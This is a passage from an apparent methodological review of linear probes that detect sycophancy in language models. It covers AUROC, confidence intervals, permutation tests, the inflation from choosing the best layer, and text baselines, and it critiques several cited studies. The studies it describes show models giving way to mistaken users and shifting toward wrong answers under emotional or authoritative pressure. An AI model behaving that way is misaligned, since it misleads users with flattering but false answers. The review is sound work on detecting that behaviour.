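Bajwa and Poesio tested their probes on 347 held-out examples per class. The examples covered the same four domains as the training data, which were cities, Spanish translations, general claims and companies.

| Tokens | Weights | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | Mean difference | 0.976 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Last | Logistic regression | 0.975 | 0.97–0.98 |
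| Attention | Logistic regression | 0.974 | 0.96–0.98 |
| Mean | Logistic regression | 0.970 | 0.96–0.98 |
| Mean | Mean difference | 0.928 | 0.91–0.94 |

The top four are practically tied. Averaging over the reply hurt only the mean-difference probe, probably because logistic regression could cancel much of the variation from the extra tokens. At the last token, where there was less variation to cancel, the simpler mean-difference probe did as well as logistic regression. It also did best on arithmetic, which was left out of training, scoring 0.879.

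Logistic regression had a clearer advantage on deception, where it reached 0.996 at the last token against 0.948 for the mean difference.

All five figures measure how well a probe detects sycophancy in prewritten replies, so they aren't directly comparable to the 0.710 that Aamir and Bin Adil got when predicting the same model's own behaviour.

### Keeping the test examples separate

When several examples come from the same question, a random split can put them in both the training and the test set. Suppose a dataset has 20 sampled replies per question, and the model nearly always gives way on questions about Kyrgyzstan. A probe could then score well by detecting that the conversation is about Kyrgyzstan. Keeping all the replies to a question on one side of the split prevents this.

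With matched pairs, a random split can also make a probe look worse than it is, because the training example most similar to a test example may be its partner, which has the opposite label. Bajwa and Poesio avoided both problems by holding out 20% of the facts rather than 20% of the replies, and by keeping pairs together during cross-validation.

For its main model, *Sycophantic Anchors* uses 1,462 sycophantic sentences from 101 conversations, about 14 per conversation. It describes its cross-validation folds as stratified, meaning each has the same mix of classes. Stratification alone does not keep sentences from one conversation in the same fold, and if they were split across folds, the reported accuracies would be too high.

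When data are scarce, researchers can leave out one question at a time. Aamir and Bin Adil fitted the probe on all questions but one, scored the exchanges about the remaining question, and repeated this for every question. They also computed the mean difference within each question before averaging over the Q questions:

w = (1/Q) Σ_q (μ_q⁺ − μ_q⁻)

This stops the probe from just separating hard questions from easy ones, but it means that only questions on which the model sometimes but not always gave way can be used. Depending on the model, there were between 17 and 84 such questions out of 568.

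Controlling for the question introduced another difference between the classes. Each question appeared once with each of four kinds of objection (plain, authoritative, emotional and social), so the two members of a pair always contained different objections. The kind of objection also affects the outcome. On 49 questions Qwen2.5-7B gave way to the plain objection but not the emotional one, and on 15 it did the reverse. A probe could therefore separate the classes partly by detecting the wording of the objection.

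To check this, Aamir and Bin Adil computed a separate direction within each kind of objection. They argue that these directions would be nearly perpendicular if the main direction mostly reflected wording. All 46 cosine similarities between them were positive, though in Qwen2.5-7B they ranged from only 0.100 to 0.501. The separate directions also resembled the main direction, with similarities of 0.277 to 0.806. Because the main direction controls for the question, this makes it less likely that the separate directions agree merely because they all pick up question difficulty. Wording is therefore unlikely to explain all of the AUROC, although it may explain part of it.

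The test set should also play no part in choosing the layer, the pooling method, the estimator or λ. For each dataset in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) use validation data to choose each method's settings and then to pick the best method, and only then compute that method's AUROC on the test set. Reporting the highest of several test results would favour methods that did well on that set by chance.

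### Probes on sparse-autoencoder features

Instead of the hidden state itself, a probe can read the features that a sparse autoencoder computes from it. Researchers train the autoencoder to reconstruct the hidden state from these features while keeping most of them at zero. In its simplest form it computes

f = ReLU(W_e h + b_e), ĥ = W_d f + b_d

Here f is the list of features, ĥ is the reconstruction, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The autoencoder that Bohacek and colleagues used turns 4,096 entries into 65,536 features, of which 91 are active on average. People can often describe what a single feature responds to, so a probe on features is easier to interpret than a probe on raw hidden states.

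Kantamneni and colleagues build such a probe by fitting a logistic regression to the 16 or 128 features whose averages differ most between the classes. They penalise the sum of the weights' absolute values instead of the sum of their squares. This sets many weights to exactly zero, which makes sense if only a few features matter.

In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to encode the MLP inputs at several layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They took each feature's maximum and mean over the tokens and trained a linear probe for sycophancy on the combined values, using about 1,200 examples. They then used the probe's weights to select about 3% of the MLP neurons for further training against sycophancy.

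The study's accuracy figures conflict. In one place, the probe on raw activations reaches 100% and the one on features 93–100%. In another, the figures are about 60% and 80%. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so it is weak evidence for either kind of probe. In the paper's printed example, the sycophantic prompt appeals to a unanimous expert panel and the other prompt is a plain question. If most training pairs are like this, a probe applied to the whole conversation could separate them by the prompt alone, which may explain the 100%.

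Kantamneni and colleagues make a much broader comparison, on 113 classification tasks, though none of the tasks they describe concerns sycophancy. With Gemma-2-9B, the probe on features performed best on validation data in 14 tasks, but adding it to the available methods slightly lowered the average test AUROC. Adding it also brought no average gain when training data was scarce or classes were imbalanced. In eight tests on altered data, ordinary logistic regression on hidden states usually outperformed it. One feature that responded to "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences and 0.64 on French ones.

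Bohacek and colleagues found that selecting features that rise steadily with sycophancy helped on new topics. But the classifier they compared it with also used sparse-autoencoder features, so the result is better evidence for their selection method than for using an autoencoder.

Feature descriptions can still reveal a shortcut. One feature in that study was automatically labelled "formal honorific salutations across multiple languages", which is consistent with a probe that detects flattery. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that a feature distinguishing AI-written from human text responded mainly to punctuation, and traced this to the AI texts ending in a full stop more often. They could reach the same conclusion by looking at the tokens an ordinary probe scored highest.

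### How many examples are enough

Natural examples of sycophancy can be rare while non-sycophantic ones are plentiful. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested whether extra negative examples help in this situation by training probes to detect spam and dishonest answers. The honesty task is close to sycophancy because it uses questions the model answers correctly until the prompt pressures it, for instance by saying that the user's boss believes something else.

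With 1 to 10 positive examples, training on all the available negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty) gave a higher AUROC than training on equal numbers of positives and negatives. The average gain across the five best probes was 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the average gain was 0.000 for spam and 0.007 for honesty.

The arithmetic of the mean difference suggests why the gain fades. If an entry of the hidden state has variance σ² within each class, the corresponding weight has variance

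σ²(1/n⁺ + 1/n⁻)

where n⁺ and n⁻ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. With five of each, this is 0.4σ². Raising the negatives to 1,750 halves it to 0.2σ², and no number of negatives can reduce it further, because the five positives account for all of what remains. With 100 of each it is already down to 0.02σ², so there is little left to gain. In logistic regression the larger class would also dominate the sum, and Tyagi and Heimersheim corrected for this by giving each positive example more weight.

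Doubling the positives with synthetic spam messages from GPT-4o-mini raised the AUROC by 0.026, about as much as doubling them with real messages. Using synthetic messages to multiply the positives by ten or twenty made the probes worse, probably because they began to fit the style of the generated text. Larger models tended to need fewer positives, though not consistently.

These results make it plausible that even the twelve natural examples from Gemma-2-9B-it could train a usable probe, but spam is a much simpler concept than deference to a mistaken user. Tyagi and Heimersheim also fixed the layer and the penalty in advance, because they had too few positives to set any aside for choosing them. Someone probing for sycophancy would have to take those settings from a related task or a similar model, or choose them using written examples and hope that the same layer works for natural ones.

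## Computing AUROC and testing it against chance

To compute a probe's AUROC, score every test example and take every pair made up of one sycophantic and one non-sycophantic example. A pair earns 1 point if the sycophantic example scores higher, half a point if the scores tie, and nothing otherwise. With n₁ sycophantic examples and n₀ others,

AUROC = total points / (n₁ × n₀)

Suppose a probe gives three sycophantic replies scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four other replies scores of 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The reply at 0.9 scores higher than all four of the other replies, and the replies at 0.6 and 0.4 each score higher than three of them. The probe ranks 10 of the 12 pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.83.

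Sorting the scores is quicker than comparing thousands of pairs. With the scores ranked from lowest to highest, the count is the sum of the sycophantic examples' ranks minus n₁(n₁ + 1)/2, where n₁ is the number of sycophantic examples. Here the ranks are 4, 5 and 7, so the count is 16 − 6 = 10. This count is the Mann–Whitney U statistic, which statisticians use to test whether one group tends to have higher values than another.

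If every pair of scores ties, AUROC is exactly 0.500. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) trained probes to detect a wrong intermediate result planted in a chain of arithmetic. Before the first layer, probes on the last token had an AUROC of exactly 0.500 in every model. This is probably because all the prompts end in the same token, which has the same vector in every prompt at that point, so the probe gives them all the same score.

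AUROC compares each sycophantic reply with every non-sycophantic one, even when the data are matched pairs. If the sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies score 0.9 and 0.7 in one pair and 0.5 and 0.3 in another, the probe ranks both pairs correctly. Its AUROC is only 0.75, because the second pair's sycophantic reply scores below the first pair's non-sycophantic one. A probe whose scores shift with the topic can therefore do better within pairs than its AUROC suggests.

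### The area under the curve

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots a probe's true-positive rate (the share of sycophantic replies it flags) against its false-positive rate (the share of other replies it flags) as the threshold for flagging a reply falls.

In the example with seven replies, a threshold just below 0.9 flags one of the three sycophantic replies and no others. Lowering it past 0.7 adds a false alarm, and lowering it past 0.6 and 0.4 catches the remaining two sycophantic replies. After that, only false alarms remain. Each non-sycophantic reply adds a strip of width 1/4 under the curve, and the strip's height is the share of sycophantic replies that score above it. The area is

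¼ × (1/3 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 10/12

which is the share of correctly ranked pairs. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained this equivalence to radiologists. One reader had rated 109 brain scans on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". The 51 abnormal and 58 normal scans form 2,958 pairs, which earned 2,642 points, for an AUROC of 0.893. With only five possible ratings there were many ties, but the pair count still matched the area exactly.

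### What AUROC ignores

AUROC averages over all thresholds, so computing it doesn't require choosing one. It also depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if they are all doubled, increased by a constant or converted to probabilities with a logistic function. Changing the class ratio doesn't affect it either, on average. If the test set contained ten copies of each non-sycophantic reply, the probe would rank 100 of 120 pairs correctly, and the AUROC would still be 0.83.

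Accuracy depends on the threshold and the class ratio. The example probe classifies five of the seven replies correctly at a threshold of 0.5 and six at 0.35. A classifier that never flags anything would get four of the seven right, or 57%. If there were ten copies of each non-sycophantic reply, it would get 93%. Gemma-2-9B-it gave way to contentless pushback on 0.8% of questions, so a probe that never flagged anything would be 99.2% accurate on that model. The probe's AUROC would be 0.5, because all its scores would tie.

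AUROC depends on the mix of examples within each class, such as the share of genuine agreements in the comparison class. It also weights every part of the ROC curve equally, including thresholds no one would use for monitoring, such as those at which half of all harmless replies cause an alarm.

### How far chance can move it

A probe with no signal will seldom get an AUROC of exactly 0.5. There are 35 ways to choose which three of the seven replies are sycophantic, and if the scores have nothing to do with sycophancy, all 35 are equally likely. Four of them give at least 10 correct pairs, so an AUROC of 0.83 or more would come up by chance 11% of the time.

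For larger samples there is a formula for the standard error, the typical distance of a signal-free result from 0.5:

SE₀ = √[(n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 n₁ n₀)]

With 50 examples per class, the standard error of AUROC under chance is 0.058, so about 95% of AUROCs from probes with no signal fall between 0.39 and 0.61. The examples form 2,500 pairs, but the pairs are not independent, because each example belongs to 50 of them and one unusually high score affects all 50. If they were independent, the standard error would be only 0.010.

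Dividing the AUROC's distance from 0.5 by SE₀ gives a z-score. With 50 examples per class, an AUROC of 0.65 gives z = 0.15/0.058 = 2.6, for a two-sided p-value of about 0.01. The calculation assumes that the examples are independent and were not used to fit the probe or choose its settings.

The size of the smaller class limits the precision. With 12 sycophantic examples, the number obtained from Gemma-2-9B-it, and 12 non-sycophantic ones, SE₀ is 0.120. Adding more non-sycophantic examples cannot reduce it below 0.083.

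### Confidence intervals

The standard error at 0.5 is the right one for testing against chance. A confidence interval needs the standard error at the AUROC actually observed, which is usually smaller. Hanley and McNeil give, for an AUROC of A,

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁ n₀)

Q₁ is the probability that two random sycophantic examples both outscore a random other example. Q₂ is the probability that one random sycophantic example outscores two random others. Both depend on how the scores are distributed, but Hanley and McNeil found that the result varies little between plausible distributions, and they suggest the approximations

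Q₁ = A / (2 − A), Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

At A = 0.5 both equal 1/3, and the formula reduces to SE₀. The 95% interval is A ± 1.96 SE.

| Examples per class | SE₀ | Significantly above 0.5 (two-sided 5% test) from | 95% interval around 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.120 | 0.74 | 0.62–0.98 |
| 50 | 0.058 | 0.61 | 0.71–0.89 |
| 100 | 0.041 | 0.58 | 0.74–0.86 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.53 | 0.78–0.82 |

Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many examples.

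*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* uses this method for a probe trained on prompts in which the user was wrong or right. On 100 false and 100 true statements, the probe for Gemma-2-2B reached an AUROC of 0.83, with an interval of 0.77 to 0.89. The whole interval is well above the chance level of 0.5, but it is wide enough that the signal could be moderate or strong.

For the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the paper reports an AUROC of 0.61, with an interval of 0.59 to 0.63 from five-fold cross-validation. If this test also had 100 examples per class, the Hanley–McNeil interval would be 0.53 to 0.69, about four times as wide. Intervals based on the spread between folds tend to be too narrow, partly because the folds share most of their training data. In simulations, *Validating the Validation* (2019) found that cross-validated AUROCs were often off by more than 0.05 and that the error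 bars frequently understated the error.

The approximations for Q₁ and Q₂ work well on real data. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compares the formula with DeLong's method, which estimates the standard error from the individual scores, on 40 drug-screening problems. The two methods agreed closely, and differed most on two problems that had only eight and sixteen examples in the smaller class.

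The symmetric interval fails when the AUROC is near 1. With 25 examples per class and an AUROC of 0.98, it runs from 0.94 to an impossible 1.02. If the probe separates the sample perfectly, the formula gives a standard error of zero, however small the sample is.

A confidence interval for AUROC and its test against chance can also disagree slightly. GraphPad Prism computes the p-value from SE₀ but the interval from the standard error at the observed AUROC. With 12 examples per class and an AUROC of 0.73, the interval is 0.53 to 0.93, which excludes 0.5, yet the p-value is 0.056. The p-value is the better guide to whether the result could be chance, because SE₀ is the standard error that would apply if there were no signal.

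### Resampling whole questions

The bootstrap estimates the uncertainty without a formula. It draws a new test set of the same size from the original one, with replacement, so some examples appear more than once and others not at all. It then recomputes the AUROC, repeats this a thousand times or more, and takes the middle 95% of results as the interval. This interval cannot extend past 1, but it also shrinks to a point when the original sample is perfectly separated.

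When several examples come from one question, the bootstrap should resample questions instead of single examples. Suppose each class has 100 replies, five to each of 20 questions, and the five replies to a question always get nearly the same score. The test set then has the precision of 20 examples per class. SE₀ is 0.092 instead of 0.041, and an AUROC must reach 0.68 instead of 0.58 to be significant.

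Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, tested probes that tell correct from incorrect answers to medical questions. Each fact had a correct and an incorrect version, and they kept the two together when resampling. They argue that treating the two versions as independent would make the intervals too narrow. With matched pairs, assuming independence can also make the intervals too wide. If a topic raises both scores in a pair, the shift cancels when those two scores are compared, and the AUROC varies less than independence would imply.

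These intervals cover only the uncertainty from sampling the test set. Different training examples would produce a different probe. To include this second source of uncertainty, researchers have to resample the training data and refit the probe each time.

### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test generates signal-free results from the data themselves. Researchers randomly reassign the labels, run the analysis again and record the AUROC. After many shuffles, the p-value is

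p = (1 + number of shuffled AUROCs at least as high as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffles)

With 999 shuffles the smallest possible p-value is 0.001.

The analysis repeated on shuffled labels has to include every step that used the labels, such as choosing the layer, pooling method and penalty, and fitting the probe. If researchers keep the chosen layer and shuffle only the labels of the test examples, only the real result benefits from the search. Shuffling also has to preserve the structure of the data. For matched pairs, this means randomly swapping the two labels within each pair. When all the replies to a question have the same label, it means shuffling labels by whole question.

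Parker, Günter and Bedo (2007), in *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies*, recommend also checking the average of the shuffled AUROCs, because a clear departure from chance probably means the evaluation is biased. For example, if someone mistakenly tested a probe with thousands of weights on its own training data, the shuffled AUROCs would be close to 1.

### What picking the best layer costs

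Researchers often fit a probe at every layer and report the highest test AUROC. Even if no layer carries any signal, the highest of many random results will be well above 0.5. The largest of 32 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.07 standard errors above the mean. With 50 examples per class, the best of 32 signal-free layers should therefore reach about

0.5 + 2.07 × 0.058 = 0.62

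This exceeds 0.61, the threshold for significance when testing a single layer. The probability that at least one of the 32 layers passes that threshold by chance is about 56%. Testing whether the best layer is above chance with a 5% risk of a false positive would require a threshold of 0.67.

A model's layers are not independent, because each adds to the residual stream it receives. An accidental pattern at one layer therefore tends to persist at the next, so picking the best layer inflates the AUROC less than it would if the layers were independent. Mishra and colleagues measured this inflation by training probes on shuffled labels at every second layer of four models, with 200 test items. The AUROC averaged 0.488 over all layers. At the best layer, the average was between 0.54 and 0.58, and the highest value was 0.622. With the real labels, the best layers scored 0.71 to 0.77, so picking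 the best layer probably raised these scores a little but cannot explain the whole result.

The same effect matters more for weak probes. For example, Aamir and Bin Adil's lowest best-layer AUROC was 0.569, and a permutation test that repeated the search over layers would show whether it exceeds chance. The effect hardly matters for Goel and colleagues' results. They chose among all layers and two pooling methods, but their AUROCs were about 0.99, where the standard error is only 0.007 with 100 examples per class.

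Searching combinations of layers multiplies the number of attempts. O'Brien and colleagues tried combinations from the last 30% of the MLP layers and kept the one that gave the most accurate probe. In Gemma-2-2B, 30% is about eight layers, which can form 255 combinations. The combinations overlap, so they amount to far fewer than 255 independent attempts, but the chosen combination's accuracy on the data used to select it would still overstate its accuracy on new data.

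Testing each layer separately has a similar problem. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* measures how strongly the hidden state at each layer favours the right answer, and compares cases where the model gave way with cases where it didn't. The difference exceeded the 95th percentile of 1,000 label shuffles at 15 of 27 layers in Gemma-2-2B, 25 of 33 in Mistral-7B and 25 of 81 in Llama-3.1-70B. Chance would produce about one, two and four such layers on average. But neighbouring layers are similar, so when one passes the threshold by chance, those next to it often do too, and counting significant layers can mislead. A stricter test compares the largest real difference across all layers with the largest difference in each shuffle.

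The simplest way to avoid the inflation is to fix the layer beforehand. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* does this by always probing the layer at 85% of the model's depth. Choosing the layer by cross-validation on the training data, as Bajwa and Poesio did, also works if there are enough examples for a separate test set.

When there are too few examples for separate training, validation and test sets, nested cross-validation can use every example for both training and testing. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) chooses the penalty this way, with the data split into five folds. To score each fold, the procedure sets it aside and tries each penalty on the other four, training on three and testing on the fourth, so that each of the four is tested on once. It then refits the probe on all four with the best penalty and scores the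 fold it set aside. The same procedure can choose a layer.

Another correction takes less compute because it doesn't refit any probes. *A generalised OMP algorithm for feature selection* (2020) applies it to gene data. The method starts from the cross-validated scores of every candidate, which here means one set of scores per layer. It resamples the examples, finds the layer with the highest AUROC on the resampled ones, and records that layer's AUROC on the examples left out. The corrected estimate is the average over many repetitions, and it tends to be slightly too low instead of too high.

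### When AUROC falls below 0.5

An AUROC of 0.4 may be noise. With 50 examples per class, it is 1.7 standard errors below chance and as likely to occur by chance as 0.6. Values far below 0.5 need an explanation other than noise.

A coding error is the easiest explanation to rule out. If the training code marks sycophantic examples as 1 and the test code marks them as 0, a probe with a true AUROC of 0.95 will appear to have 0.05. Scoring the training examples with the test code will reveal the mistake, because their AUROC will also be far below 0.5.

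Cross-validation on small samples can also lower the AUROC. Suppose researchers have 10 sycophantic and 10 non-sycophantic examples, with no signal to distinguish them, and leave out one at a time. When they leave out a sycophantic example, 9 of the remaining 19 are sycophantic, so a classifier that has learned only the class proportions gives it a score of 0.47. When they leave out a non-sycophantic example, 10 of the remaining 19 are sycophantic, so it gets 0.53. Every sycophantic example therefore scores below every non-sycophantic one, and the AUROC is 0.

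Parker and colleagues found less extreme versions of this in simulations with ten-fold cross-validation, where random data could give AUROCs below 0.3. The problem arises when researchers pool the scores from all folds into one ranking, because each fold's scores come from a slightly different classifier. They can avoid it by averaging AUROCs computed within each fold. This doesn't work when each fold is a single example, which forms no pairs. Researchers can instead drop a random training example or two so that every training set has the same class proportions. Classifiers that compare an example only with the class averages are not affected, so a mean-difference probe like Aamir and Bin Adil's should largely avoid the problem.

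Cross-validation has another, milder downward bias. *Bootstrap Bias Corrected Cross Validation applied to Super Learning* (2020) attributes most of it to the smaller training sets. When its models trained on 90% of the sample, their AUROC on new data was much closer to the cross-validated estimate. This bias makes a real signal look weaker but does not by itself push the AUROC below 0.5.

A probe's direction can also reverse on new data. Suppose the sycophantic replies in the training set are shorter than the others, and the probe learns to detect short replies. If the sycophantic replies in the test set are longer than the others, the AUROC will be below 0.5 even though the code is correct.

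Goel and colleagues found reversals of this kind in measures of the model's uncertainty about the next token. They decided beforehand to treat greater uncertainty as a sign of a planted error. One measure, based on the probabilities of the generated tokens, had an AUROC of 0.622 in Llama-3.1-8B but 0.345 in Qwen3-4B with extended reasoning switched on. Another, the highest uncertainty at any token, had an AUROC of 0.308 in Qwen3-4B with extended reasoning. Qwen3-4B tended to be less uncertain when the context contained an error, so no single choice of sign would have worked for both models.

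*Feature Analysis of Encrypted Malicious Traffic* (2023) gives the common advice to reverse a classifier's decisions when its AUROC is below 0.5, which turns an AUROC of x into 1 − x. The arithmetic is right, but researchers who do this after seeing the test result are using the test labels to fit the probe. When there is no signal, flipping every AUROC below 0.5 produces an average of 0.55 with 50 examples per class and 0.60 with 12. Also picking the best of 32 independent layers raises the average for 50 examples per class to about 0.64.

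The sign of the probe's direction therefore has to be chosen using the training data or validation data separate from the test set. If the test AUROC is 0.3 and the sample is large, the scores carry information about the label, and a two-sided test will detect this, but the probe has failed at the task it was trained for. Researchers who suspect that the reversed direction works need to test it on new examples.

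### Significant is not the same as large

A p-value measures how easily chance could have produced a result, so it depends on the size of the sample as well as the size of the effect. With 10,000 examples per class, an AUROC of 0.51 is significantly above chance (p = 0.01), even though the probe ranks only 51 of every 100 pairs correctly. With 12 per class, an AUROC of 0.73 is not significant, but the true AUROC could be 0.8 or higher. The AUROC and its confidence interval are therefore needed to judge how well the probe ranks replies.

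We can get a rough sense of how large an AUROC is by assuming that the scores in both classes are normally distributed with the same spread. Under that assumption, the table shows how many standard deviations apart the class averages would be for each AUROC, and the best accuracy any threshold could achieve when the classes are the same size.

| AUROC | Distance between averages | Best accuracy |
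|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.36 | 57% |
| 0.70 | 0.74 | 64% |
| 0.80 | 1.19 | 72% |
| 0.90 | 1.81 | 82% |

A probe with an AUROC of 0.80 would still misclassify more than a quarter of the replies. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* therefore treats its probes as research tools, not as monitors ready for use. Their AUROCs were 0.83 to 0.85 in the three larger models tested.

A probe may have a large and significant AUROC without detecting sycophancy. In the example built from Gupta and colleagues' benchmark audit, a probe that detected only whether the user's objection named an answer would have an AUROC of about 0.65. With 50 independent examples per class, that AUROC is significant at the 1% level, and more data would make it more significant.

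## Comparing the probe with baselines stronger than chance

A probe whose scores are unrelated to the label gets an AUROC of 0.5, and many shallow classifiers do better. Sycophantic replies agree with the user and often apologise or praise, so a classifier that detects any of these will beat chance even if it can't detect deference to a mistaken user. Comparing the probe with a particular simpler method on the same examples is more informative. If the probe does better, it must be doing something the simpler method doesn't, though that need not be detecting sycophancy.

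### Agreement alone

An agreement detector gives a score of 1 to every reply that agrees with the user and 0 to every other reply. Its AUROC follows from the make-up of the data. All sycophantic agreements score 1, so they beat corrections, which score 0, and tie with genuine agreements. If genuine agreements make up a share g of the comparison class and corrections make up the rest, then

AUROC = (1 − g) + g/2 = 1 − g/2

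In Bajwa and Poesio's training data, the share of non-sycophantic examples that are genuine agreements (g) is 0.29, so the agreement detector would have an AUROC of 0.71 + 0.29/2 = 0.855. If there were no genuine agreements, its AUROC would be 1, and no probe could score higher.

On held-out examples from the same domains, their five probes scored between 0.928 and 0.976. The held-out facts were a fifth of the total, so the mix should be close to 29% there too, and all five probes beat the agreement detector. As Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge, they didn't measure the AUROC on sycophantic against genuine agreements alone. Their overall figures do set a lower limit on it. AUROC is an average over pairs, so

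AUROC = 0.71 × A_corrections + 0.29 × A_genuine

where the two terms on the right are the AUROCs against each part of the comparison class. A_corrections can't exceed 1. For the best probe, A_genuine must therefore be at least (0.976 − 0.71)/0.29 = 0.92, and for the weakest at least 0.75. An agreement detector would get 0.5 on these pairs. The result for the best probe is not sensitive to the exact mix, since a share of 25% would still give at least 0.90.

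The arithmetic results are harder to judge because Bajwa and Poesio's description of this test set, which has 500 examples per class, doesn't give the share of genuine agreements in the comparison class. If it was 29% again, an agreement detector would score 0.855. Three of the five probes scored lower than that, at 0.802 to 0.847. The other two scored 0.861 and 0.879, but the interval for the 0.861 probe, 0.84 to 0.88, includes 0.855. If the share was 50%, the agreement detector would score only 0.75, and all five probes would beat it.

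The same calculation applies to Vennemeyer and colleagues, who score each direction by how well it ranks one behaviour above all the others. With equal numbers in the four cells, a third of the examples that aren't sycophantic agreement are genuine agreement, so an agreement detector gets an AUROC of 2/3 + 1/6 = 0.83. The AUROCs in layers 5 to 15 (0.6 to 0.8) are below this, and those in layers 20 to 30 (above 0.97) are well above it. A detector of false replies would also get 0.83 on this mix, because a third of the other examples are mistaken disagreements, so detecting falsehood alone can't explain the later layers' AUROCs either. In Bajwa and Poesio's data, every comparison reply is true, so a falsehood detector would get 1, and their probes could be beating the agreement detector just by detecting falsehood.

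### Counting words

A common text baseline gives each word in a reply a weight, known as TF-IDF:

weight = (times the word occurs in the reply) × log(N / N_w)

A TF-IDF baseline weights each occurrence of a word by ln(N/N_w), where N is the number of replies in the data and N_w is the number that contain the word. Among 1,000 replies, a word that appears in 50 gets a weight of 3.0 per occurrence, and one that appears in 980 gets 0.02. A logistic regression then predicts the label from these weights. This baseline ignores word order and uses no world knowledge, so a probe that can't beat it may be detecting little more than vocabulary.

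*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* compared probes with baselines stronger than chance for factual and opinion sycophancy. In its conversations, the assistant corrects or disagrees with the user, the user objects with one of ten stock phrases, and the model under study then replies.

| Model | Kind | Probe AUROC | Text AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Factual | 0.91 | 0.88 |
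| Llama-3.1-8B | Opinion | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Factual | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Opinion | 0.93 | 0.91 |

The probe for factual sycophancy in Gemma has a nearly perfect AUROC, compared with 0.5 for chance, but counting words does almost as well. This may be because sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies use different wording. One sycophantic reply begins "You are absolutely right to challenge me! My apologies," while a reply labelled non-sycophantic begins "Okay, I understand you disagree." The researchers also cut each reply down to the part that states the model's position, which probably made such wording more prominent.

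The study overstates its result when it concludes that the probes, particularly in Llama, capture at least a little structure "not recoverable from text alone". A model computes its hidden states from the text, so a sufficiently capable text classifier could in principle recover the same label. The gap shows only that the probes use something word counts miss, which could be as ordinary as negation or word order. Each test set also had only about 100 examples, and although the study averaged over five random splits, it gives no intervals for the gaps.

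A weak text baseline can also make a probe look better than it is. A word counter can't detect that "18 − 12 = 5" is false, so it would probably do badly on Bajwa and Poesio's arithmetic replies. A probe could easily beat it just by detecting false arithmetic. Beating a text classifier is therefore stronger evidence for a probe when the classifier could realistically have learned the shortcut in question.

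### Text and hidden states in reasoning models

*Sycophantic Anchors* reports both a much larger gap in the probe's favour and a large gap against it. It covers four reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Three are based on Llama and Qwen and were trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. The fourth, Falcon-H1R-7B, combines attention with Mamba layers, which carry information from token to token in a separate internal state.

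The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write conversations in which a user shares a worry or a personal story, asks a school science question and suggests a wrong answer. In one, a tsunami destroyed the village of the user's grandmother, and the user suggests that tidal waves and sedimentation are the most common events at the edges of tectonic plates. The researchers used a question only if the model answered it correctly in more than half of ten attempts when shown neither the story nor the suggestion.

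The researchers labeled each sentence in the model's reasoning by its effect on the model's answer. To measure this effect, they cut the reasoning off just before the sentence, let the model finish 20 times and counted the right answers. They then did the same with the sentence left in.

importance = accuracy without the sentence − accuracy with it

A sentence with an importance of at least 0.5 is a sycophantic anchor. For example, if 16 of 20 completions are right without the sentence and 6 of 20 are right with it, its importance is 0.5. A sentence that raises accuracy by at least 0.5 is a correct-reasoning anchor. In the tsunami conversation, the anchor is the sentence where the model brings up the village and leans towards the user's answer. The log-ratio of the right answer's probability to the wrong one's drops from 5.4 to −2.4 there.

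Such labels have the advantage of not depending on whether a sentence sounds sycophantic. But they may be less exact than their definition suggests, because the reported counts are hard to reconcile with it. Accuracy can fall by 0.5 at most twice before it has to recover, yet for the Llama model the study reports 1,462 sycophantic anchors and only 360 sentences that raised accuracy by 0.5 or more.

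The study reports balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so guessing gives 50%. Probes on the last token of each sentence told sycophantic anchors from correct-reasoning ones with a balanced accuracy of 84.6% in the Llama model, 79.3% in Falcon, and 76.1% and 73.8% in the larger and smaller Qwen models. Telling sycophantic anchors from neutral sentences was usually harder, at 73.2% to 77.5%. The comparison with TF-IDF used a looser threshold, an importance of at least 0.2:

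| Model | Probe | Word counts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | 91.9% | 76.7% | +15.2 |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 75.2% | 72.3% | +2.9 |
| Qwen, 7B | 74.0% | 74.4% | −0.4 |
| Falcon, 7B | 67.2% | 75.9% | −8.7 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the probe's lead was 3.1 points in the smaller Qwen model and 5.1 points in the larger one. In Llama, the lead was about 15 points at every threshold.

According to *Sycophantic Anchors*, the Llama result shows that sycophancy is an internal state that isn't visible in the text. But if the study put sentences from the same conversation in both the training and test data, the probe could have scored higher by using the hidden state to identify the conversation. A text classifier based only on the words in the sentence would have less information for doing this. The comparison would be fairer if each conversation were kept entirely in one set and the text classifier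 were given all the text up to the end of the sentence.

For Falcon, the study suggests that the Mamba layers hold the information where the probe can't reach it. As evidence, it reports that probes at layers 21, 27 and 34 scored exactly 50%, but its main results give 79.3% at layer 34. A simpler explanation would be that the probe used only one token, while the text classifier used every word. A probe that averages over the sentence could test this.

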